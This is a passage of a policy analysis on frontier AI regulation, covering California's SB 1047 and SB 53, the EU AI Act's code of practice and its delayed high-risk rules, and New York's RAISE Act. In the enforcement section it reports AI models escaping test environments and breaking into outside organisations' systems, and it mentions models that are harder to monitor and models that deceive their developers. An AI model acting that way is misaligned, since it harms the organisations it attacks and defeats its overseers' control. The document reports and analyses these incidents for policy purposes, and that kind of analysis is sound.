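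The August amendments went further, and many of them followed requests that Anthropic (2024) had sent to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill that passed.

| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
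| Before any harm occurs, punish only missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for unsafe conduct require harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General can seek a court order over any breach |
| Treat the quality of the protocol as evidence of reasonable care | Adopted |
| Leave the protocol's content to the company | Partly adopted: state guidance is not binding, but the bill lists what a protocol must cover |
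| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and model access | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not adopted; the limit stays at 72 hours |
| Protect only developers' own employees as whistleblowers | Not adopted; contractors' staff keep protection |

Legislators also changed the standard of conduct. Until August a protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The final bill required "reasonable care", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, calls the default standard in common law. A developer that took sensible precautions would then have a defence if a disaster still happened.

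The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and its allies told Newsom that the changes to the bill addressed peripheral matters, such as perjury, and left most of their core concerns in place (CCIA, 2024).

### The developers' letters

Meta objected mainly to the bill's effect on open-weight models, which it released more freely than its large American rivals. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill imposed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He also complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because industry and governments had not yet agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that he also argued developers would stop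 sharing their models because they would be liable for situations they could not prevent, leaving start-ups with only a handful to build on.

Sherman was right that the tests were immature, and Anthropic said much the same. But in July 2023 Meta and six other companies had promised the White House that they would test their systems before releasing them, partly with independent experts, so Meta evidently thought some useful testing was possible. Under the bill, a court might judge whether Meta's tests were good enough, a decision the promise had left to Meta.

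Google warned legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Wiener answered such predictions by pointing out that technology companies had said everyone would leave if California passed its 2018 privacy law, but they stayed. Google had already published its own safety framework, so the requirement to have one would have changed little for the company, but the bill would have added outside enforcement.

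OpenAI (2024) argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that a clear federal framework would help the country keep its lead over China, while the state bill would slow innovation and drive talent away. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Objecting to state regulation is fair when the federal government is likely to act, but Wiener had no confidence that it would, and the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Altman had told the Senate the year before that it was "vital" for companies to follow safety requirements that included external testing before release, which is close to what SB 1047 demanded.

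Some former OpenAI staff disagreed with the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that year, supported the bill. He told CalMatters that he saw a breach of internal safety rules in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He said the bill would have prevented the breach or led someone to report it promptly.

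Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. In July, Anthropic wrote in a letter that it did not support the bill as written, and might not support it if legislators accepted only some of its amendments. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that the law should provide them, but it objected to officials dictating precautions in a field with no established best practice. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety framework when it first applied it to a product, and it described such documents as "wet clay". It therefore proposed a system of deterrence in which each company would choose its own precautions, be required to be honest about them, and share liability if a poor choice led to a catastrophe.

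A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between its own version and the original and judged that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei thought that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. He agreed that Congress might in theory be the better body to deal with it, but doubted that it would act in time. He still worried that auditors might have to decide whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", a much broader question than whether it had followed its own protocol. He ended by arguing that any law should make safety practices transparent, reward effective ones, and limit collateral damage. Anthropic returned to these three aims in an essay that October.

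Anthropic had an interest here too, because it already had a safety framework in operation and a competitor without one would have had more work to do. It called the burden feasible "for companies like ours". Anthropic's deterrence model also has a gap that its letters don't resolve. Liability deters a company only up to what the company is worth, and a catastrophe with mass casualties could cost far more. Some power to act before harm occurs would cover the gap, but Anthropic worked harder to narrow that power than any other part of the bill.

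### The case for punishing misuse

Trade groups supported the companies with a simpler message. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a letter the Assembly committee quotes, complained that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024), an association of internet companies, objected that the bill would regulate "model development instead of misuse". The AI Alliance, launched by IBM and Meta, asked legislators in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* to focus on how people use models, particularly where public safety is at stake. Developers had made the same argument in Brussels, where they said that only the deployer knows how a model is used.

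The argument for regulating misuse rather than models is strongest for deliberate attacks. A model that can find a flaw in a power company's software will find it for both the engineer who wants to repair it and the criminal who wants to exploit it. A law that suppresses this ability takes it from both, while a law against the attack burdens only the criminal. Such laws already exist, and as the Chamber of Commerce argued, liability should rest with the person who intended the harm.

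The developer also can't foresee everything that others will do with a copy of its model. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) objected that nobody can certify a model as free of hazards when someone else may remove all its protections. The best evidence for this point came from the Assembly committee, which favoured the bill. Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned another developer's model (trained it further on new data) became legally responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or at most about 200,000 tokens. By the usual six-FLOP rule, training a 405-billion-parameter model on 200,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly one sixty-millionth of the bill's threshold. The committee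 said it was not clear that a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range.

A developer might test a model honestly, release it, and then, after a disaster, face a court that knows in hindsight which test it should have run. The cautious response is to stop publishing weights. This worried people with no stake in the largest companies. Mozilla (2024) joined Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the research group EleutherAI in a letter that supported the bill's goals but feared for the open-source community. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, raised the same fear in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the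 lead in open models without the bill, so it cannot have been the deciding factor.

### Why supporters wanted tests before release

Supporters answered that punishment comes too late for harms of this size because it cannot undo deaths. The attacker may also be abroad, unable to pay damages, or dead, and prosecution does little to deter someone who expects to die. Those who handle the model before the attacker does are therefore best placed to prevent the harm. Before release, only the developer has the model, and after an open-weight release nobody can recall it.

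A developer that is unsure how others will modify its model therefore has reason to try some modifications itself. Its staff can fine-tune the model on hazardous material, strip out its refusals and see what it will do. The bill's requirement to test for later modifications suggested this kind of work, and "reasonable care" doesn't require staff to think of everything. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, argued in the same article in The Markup that technology firms were merely facing the standards that apply to nearly all other American products. Wiener also wanted to turn voluntary promises into law because, in his view, nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face.

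In its July letter, Anthropic tried to explain why AI differs from other tools. Courts rightly don't hold a laptop's maker liable when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer, however, can train a model to refuse such requests. Anthropic argued that developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

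Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the refusals stay in place and the developer can watch for abuse. It works less well for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away. The developer's remaining options are to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data or to withhold the weights. Wiener insisted that his bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", and for models without catastrophic abilities he was right. But a court might well conclude that reasonable care meant not publishing a model that would give precise instructions for a devastating cyberattack after an afternoon of cheap fine-tuning. Supporters would call that the purpose of the bill. Meta's objection is strongest for models between these extremes, where tests suggest some danger but nobody can say how much. The bill gave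 developers of such models little guidance before they had to decide whether to publish the weights.

### A downloaded model and a power grid

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computation to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes its weights. A stranger downloads a copy and spends $5,000 fine-tuning it on hacking material until it stops refusing to help with cyberattacks. He follows its precise instructions to break into the control systems of a regional electricity network, causing $600 million in damage. He is guilty of a crime and liable for the damage with or without SB 1047. The bill's versions differ on whether the developer is also legally responsible.

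The early version of the bill, from April 2024, would have placed duties on the developer before the attack. If the developer could not rule out a hazardous capability, including one that appeared only after fine-tuning, it would have needed a way to shut down every copy of the model, which is impossible for copies on strangers' computers. It also could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use a derivative to cause this sort of harm. After the attack, the Attorney General could have sought damages and a fine if the developer had ignored that risk or had declared the model safe without good grounds. Even this version would not have made the developer automatically liable for whatever a stranger did.

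**The bill as passed.** The damage is above $500 million and the model gave precise instructions, so this is a critical harm unless the instructions were reasonably available elsewhere. The developer has no duty to shut down the stranger's copy. The Attorney General would have to prove a breach, for example that the developer never tested what cheap fine-tuning could do. A court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether staff followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The developer would probably win if it had been careful. If not, it could owe the full damages plus a fine of up to $15 million, and it could not use its licence terms to pass that liability to the people who downloaded the model.

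The final wording appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, its definition of a "derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The developer's lawyers could argue that a $5,000 modification put the copy outside the bill, and the Attorney General could reply that the original model had still materially enabled the harm.

California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so the electricity company could sue the developer for negligence without any new statute. It would have to persuade a court that the developer owed it a duty, failed to take ordinary care and thereby caused the loss, even though a criminal had acted in between. Courts commonly ask whether such a crime was foreseeable, and their answer is hard to predict for a technology this new.

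CCIA told Newsom that the bill held developers liable for any harm from a model built on theirs, even if they had no part in building the new model. This exaggerates the final text, under which a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law. The bill's additions to existing law were a clear duty, a public document for judging the developer's conduct, and a state official who could go to court before anyone was hurt.

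### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepts much of the supporters' case. He writes that California cannot wait for a catastrophe before it acts, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors must face severe and enforceable consequences. He then makes two main objections.

One of Newsom's objections is that, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models may prove equally or more dangerous. This is a common criticism of compute thresholds, and a good one. The agency's power to update the threshold would not have solved the problem, because the $100 million floor would have remained. But the objection is an argument for covering more models, since leaving the large ones unregulated as well doesn't make the public safer. None of the companies that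 opposed the bill was asking for wider coverage.

He also objects that the bill ignores whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applies stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The trade groups made the same argument in nearly the same terms. It suits harms such as a biased hiring tool, where the setting creates the danger, but not the harms in SB 1047. Someone can ask a chatbot for help with a weapon outside any high-risk setting, such as a hospital or a bank, and the request looks from the outside like ordinary question answering, a language model's most basic function. The bill's duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to repeat its safety tests for each poem or summary the model wrote.

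The two objections are hard to satisfy together, because meeting the first would require rules that cover any dangerous model, including small ones not yet put to any sensitive use, while meeting the second would require rules that depend on use. Newsom comes closest to reconciling them when he says that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science" about what AI systems can do. This is an argument for capability thresholds, which are not part of either objection.

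Newsom's veto message addresses only some of the arguments in the developers' letters. Like Google, he is concerned about California's industry, and he opens by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His call for evidence resembles Meta's complaint about missing standards, and he points to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, which a coalition of trade associations had asked legislators to wait for. But he never mentions open-weight models or liability for other people's misuse, the subjects on which Meta and CCIA had pressed hardest. He also rejects OpenAI's main argument, saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does not act. Anthropic had proposed a remedy for his worry about adaptability, which was to let companies write and revise their own protocols. The bill had largely adopted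 this proposal, but Newsom doesn't discuss it.

Supporters of the bill saw the veto as a victory for corporate power. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reports that Wiener called it a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* argues that the governor overstated the burden, since the bill mostly told companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Opponents' earlier criticism suggested a different explanation, that Newsom vetoed the bill because it was badly aimed. The coalition behind the NetChoice letter, which the R Street Institute also published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), described itself as coming from across the ideological spectrum and called the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted".

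The message fits both explanations. Its argument about use matches the opponents' letters, but Newsom may have repeated that argument because he found it persuasive. He had publicly warned that spring against overregulating in pursuit of "a shiny object", while also saying that inventors such as Geoffrey Hinton, who wanted regulation, deserved a response. Some of the pressure also came from outside the companies. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) mentions criticism from prominent Democrats.

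When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would work on new safeguards with experts including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The resulting working group still leaned towards a compute threshold, and Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, kept one.

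## The EU code of practice and the delay of the high-risk rules

The EU AI Act sets goals for developers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the method open. For instance, developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act doesn't list the tests they have to run. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write a code of practice that would fill in the missing detail.

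Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories benefit from "increased trust". The legal duties are the same either way. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern every developer of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter concerns only models in the Act's systemic-risk class, generally those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

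### Who could take part in the drafting

More than 1,000 people and organisations told the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, that they were interested in taking part, and nearly 400 organisations took part. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with participants and confidential lobby papers. It reports that the AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said the AI Office never sent those organisations the promised minutes.

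These organisations had working-group meetings and crowded plenaries instead. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During a meeting they could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third of three drafts. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said officials told participants at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that a few leading American companies again had privileged access near the end of the drafting.

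In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders did outnumber developers, but attending a plenary where nobody can speak gives a participant much less influence than meeting the people writing the text.

The Commission did not answer the two groups' questions before they published. There were good reasons to hold the workshops. The drafters needed to know how long a test for dangerous capabilities takes and what it costs, which developers know best, and a code that no developer would sign would have been of little use. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that one could see the arrangement as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. But these reasons don't explain why the AI Office kept the minutes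 from everyone else, who might have been able to check the developers' claims about cost and feasibility.

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups took a second complaint, about the consultants who supported the AI Office, to the European Ombudsman. The lead firm, Wavestone, received a partner award from Microsoft at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. Another consortium member, the think tank CEPS, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. Sources said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, so a biased consultant could have affected what the drafters read, but the investigators give no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a public management professor they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

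### What changed between the drafts

The code's text provides better evidence of influence. The table tracks three contested points from the second draft (December 2024) to the final version (July 2025).

| Point | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | Optional, unless foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | Outside the fixed list, but an example to consider when looking for other systemic risks |
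| Training data bought or obtained from others | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
| Copyright infringement by the finished model | A ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technical safeguards against infringing output, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of use |

In papers sent to member governments, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that discrimination should move to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the companies coordinated. That is hard to dispute, though a shared trade association might have supplied the wording.

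The drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital rights organisation, rejects this reading as too narrow because the Act's recitals name harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. ANSA (2025) reports that a group of current and former members of the European Parliament also objected, urging Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to reject the code if it failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy.

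The final safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute republishes with a statement from its chairs, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people

A developer must also consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, but decides for itself whether they are systemic. This largely follows developers' argument since 2022 that such harms depend on how someone uses a model, and that the Act's rules on high-risk uses should therefore deal with problems such as a biased hiring tool. Civil-society organisations protested that the third draft left the assessment of these risks entirely to the firms that build products on the models.

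Companies fought hardest over copyright. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter, and Google and Microsoft complained that the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof" by making developers demonstrate compliance. The changes on third-party datasets favored the companies, as the duty was first weakened and then removed. The third draft also loosened the rule on infringing output, but the final code made it firm again.

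Industry got less of what it wanted on external evaluation. Someone at a non-profit who followed the drafting told the investigators that companies had resisted it, though far less than the copyright measures. Google had called a general requirement for external testing unworkable in 2023. The final chapter nevertheless requires signatories to have systemic-risk models tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. Signatories are excused from external testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while few organisations are equipped to test frontier models.

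### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is absent.

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the code, that it would sign. In an update to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), the company said that signing showed its commitment to "continuity, reliability, and trust" and reinforced safety measures it had already pioneered, such as its 2023 safety framework. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026) presents the company as the first US-based developer to sign. This is consistent with the public announcements, as Anthropic's came on 21 July and Google's on 30 July. Anthropic said that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability.

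Google signed the code with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, hoped the code would give Europeans access to "secure, first-rate AI tools" and wrote that the final version came closer to supporting innovation than the early ones. Kroet (2025) reports that he still worried about departures from EU copyright law and steps that slow approvals.

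Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the code's safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Early in 2025, Meta threatened not to sign the code without significant changes. The third draft contained several changes the industry had wanted, but Meta still refused to sign. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement quoted by Brussels Signal (2025) that the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers". He also objected that its measures went far beyond the Act.

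Kaplan's second objection has some basis. For example, the Act requires evaluations with adversarial testing, but its articles don't require outsiders to carry them out, while the code generally does. But the code describes only one way to comply. Meta was free to meet the Act's duties differently, though by refusing to sign it had to persuade the AI Office that its own method was good enough. For the companies that did sign, much of the safety chapter resembled what they had already promised in their own frameworks, so signing was less of a burden than it would have been for a developer without one.

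### The campaign for a pause

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final code appeared, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act. They wanted it to cover both the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and the rules for high-risk uses, due in August 2026. The American government had also pressed for delay. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, criticising the code as too burdensome and arguing for pausing the Act.

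The Commission publicly ruled out a pause the next day, and the duties for models took effect on schedule in August 2025. On 19 November, however, it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Euronews (2025) reported that companies using AI to analyse CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications would have until December 2027 to comply.

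Officially, the high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards were late. A hiring-software firm, for instance, must show that its tool is accurate and its data are suitable, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn those general requirements into specific procedures. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before the rules applied. Governments were also late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point.

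The omnibus had both supporters and critics, and Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) describes its "simplification" as deregulation likely to benefit business interests. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the part on AI on 8 July 2026. Cooley, a law firm, gives 27 July as the date it entered into force, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The new dates are:

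- **2 December 2026:** bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 must also mark their output in a machine-readable way by this date.
- **2 December 2027:** rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit, sixteen months later than planned.
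- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, a year later than planned.

### How closely the omnibus matches industry requests

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares passages from the Commission's proposal with what companies had asked for in lobby papers. On the AI Act, the groups find matches on the delay, the public register of AI systems, and the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

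The Commission's proposal on the register very closely matches what industry requested. Under Article 49(2) of the original Act, a provider that exempted its own system from the high-risk rules had to record this in a public database. Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, said that a provider with concrete reasons for the exemption "should not be required to register". The Commission proposed deleting that paragraph. Microsoft had wanted much the same in 2023. DigitalEurope, whose members include all the largest technology companies, asked for the whole database to be abolished, which the Commission did not propose.

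But the comparison covers the proposal, not the final law. The Council wanted to restore the duty to register exempted systems, and Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, lists registration in the database among the subjects settled in the final text, so the proposed deletion seems not to have survived the negotiations intact. A campaign that the Commission listened to could still fail in the Council and Parliament.

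The groups were right that the proposal matched Google's request on sensitive data, but the passage they quoted doesn't prove it. Google asked for permission to process such data for bias detection in "all AI systems and general purpose AI models". The quoted passage covers only high-risk systems, for which the Act already allowed this processing. The next paragraph of the proposed article extends the permission to other systems and models where the processing is necessary and proportionate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final law extends the legal basis for some of this processing.

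The delay matches DigitalEurope's request less closely. The group wanted the high-risk rules to start at least twelve months after the relevant standards came out. The Commission took up the idea of tying the start to the standards, but it proposed a gap of only six months for uses such as hiring and added final dates that would apply whether or not the standards were ready. Legislators then dropped the link to standards and kept the final dates, so DigitalEurope got a postponement but not the open-ended one it had asked for. The Commission would have had a reason to act on the late standards even without lobbying, so the resemblance alone can't show how much the companies contributed.

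### Rules on uses wait while rules on models apply

In 2023 Google, Microsoft and Mistral all argued that the law should regulate high-risk uses rather than models. But from August 2026 the Commission could fine developers that broke the rules on models, sixteen months before most of the rules on high-risk uses were due to apply.

Not every developer helped bring about the delay. Mistral's part is the hardest to reconcile with its earlier position. Its chief executive had said that one cannot regulate an engine without a use, then signed a letter asking to postpone the rules on uses as well. Meta wanted to "first pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act, according to a submission that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote. The two groups quote no such request from Google or Microsoft in their own names, though both belong to DigitalEurope, and nothing from OpenAI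 or Anthropic. OpenAI did praise the Commission in its January 2026 blueprint for easing "compliance timelines for local players", although the delay applies equally to American companies.

Frontier developers benefit from this delay mostly indirectly, because their customers in hiring, banking or education can buy with fewer formalities. For a hiring tool, most of the postponed work falls on the software firm that builds the tool, and some on the employer. Manufacturers and banks had a more direct interest, which may be why so many signatories of the July letter came from companies that use AI rather than train frontier models. Mistral and Meta sought a pause on the model rules, which would have helped frontier developers most, but did not get it.

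Job applicants lose more, because discrimination was removed from the code's list of mandatory risks, partly on the argument that it depends on how a model is used, and the Act's main rules on discriminatory uses were then delayed to the end of 2027. Until then, a developer in the systemic-risk class can decide that bias in hiring is not a systemic risk of its model, and the software firm has no duty under the Act to test its hiring tool for bias. General discrimination law and the EU's data protection rules still apply to the employer, but an applicant usually has to suspect the tool before she can use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's required studies of effects on fundamental rights are also not due until 2 December 2027.

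### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The AI Office's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to correct a fault. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and impose the Act's fines.

So far the AI Office has asked providers questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. He describes supervision before that month as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received further questions about how they meet their extra duties.

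The AI Office soon had two specific incidents from the summer to ask about. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

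In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these as the first test of enforcement. According to Uuk's newsletter, officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

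In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open the investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December 2026, it had announced neither a formal investigation nor a fine against either company.

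Any case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, since both companies' models escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The dispute is over when a developer's duties begin. If they begin only at release, the Act doesn't cover a model that breaks into another company's systems beforehand, however much damage it does. The Commission's guidelines suggest that duties begin earlier, since they date a model's life from its first large training run. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a code that requires them to assess the risk of loss of control. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so a court might well side with the companies, at least for models that were not yet on the market.

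In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and another non-profit, CeSIA, asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers against developers, up to fines and removal from the market. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, also noted that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, a weakness that fines would not fix. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computation a developer has used and what its evaluations found. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

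## State transparency laws and the push for a single federal standard

Early in 2025, a few months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. It required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they had published, and report serious incidents to the state. It did not include a duty to take reasonable care or a power to stop an unsafe release. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed laws based on much the same text, while the White House and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI.

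### What California requires

Most of SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers, which pass both the 10^26 FLOP compute and $500 million revenue thresholds. A company that passes only the compute threshold has far fewer obligations. It must report serious incidents and, with each new model, publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions.

The duties of a large developer, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), are:

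1. Publish a safety framework. It has to explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards follow, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that its own staff use.
2. Follow the framework and review it every year. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
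3. With each new model, publish a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card, the technical report that developers already publish with most releases, can serve this purpose.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
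5. Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The company may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also may not retaliate against staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as a software engineer who notices a problem, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

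A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The state Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. For the smallest company in the "large" class, the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine more than ten times as high for a first violation.

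The law lets each company decide what its framework promises, so California can punish a developer for breaking its promises but has little power over one whose promises are weak. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to delay any model that gives a novice substantial help. It would break the law by skipping the test. A competitor that promises only that its staff will consider biological risks before each release could release the same model after a short meeting and may well have complied.

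The rules on incidents also have a gap. A critical safety incident must cause death or injury, cause a catastrophe, or involve a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, nobody was hurt, so the break-in probably did not count unless the models had also deceived OpenAI. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, but Wiener narrowed it to answer opponents. OpenAI now wants to close part of this gap. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that developers should have to notify an organisation promptly when their models get past its security without permission and reach its protected systems.

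### New York's law before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047. It covered companies based on how much they spent on computation, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

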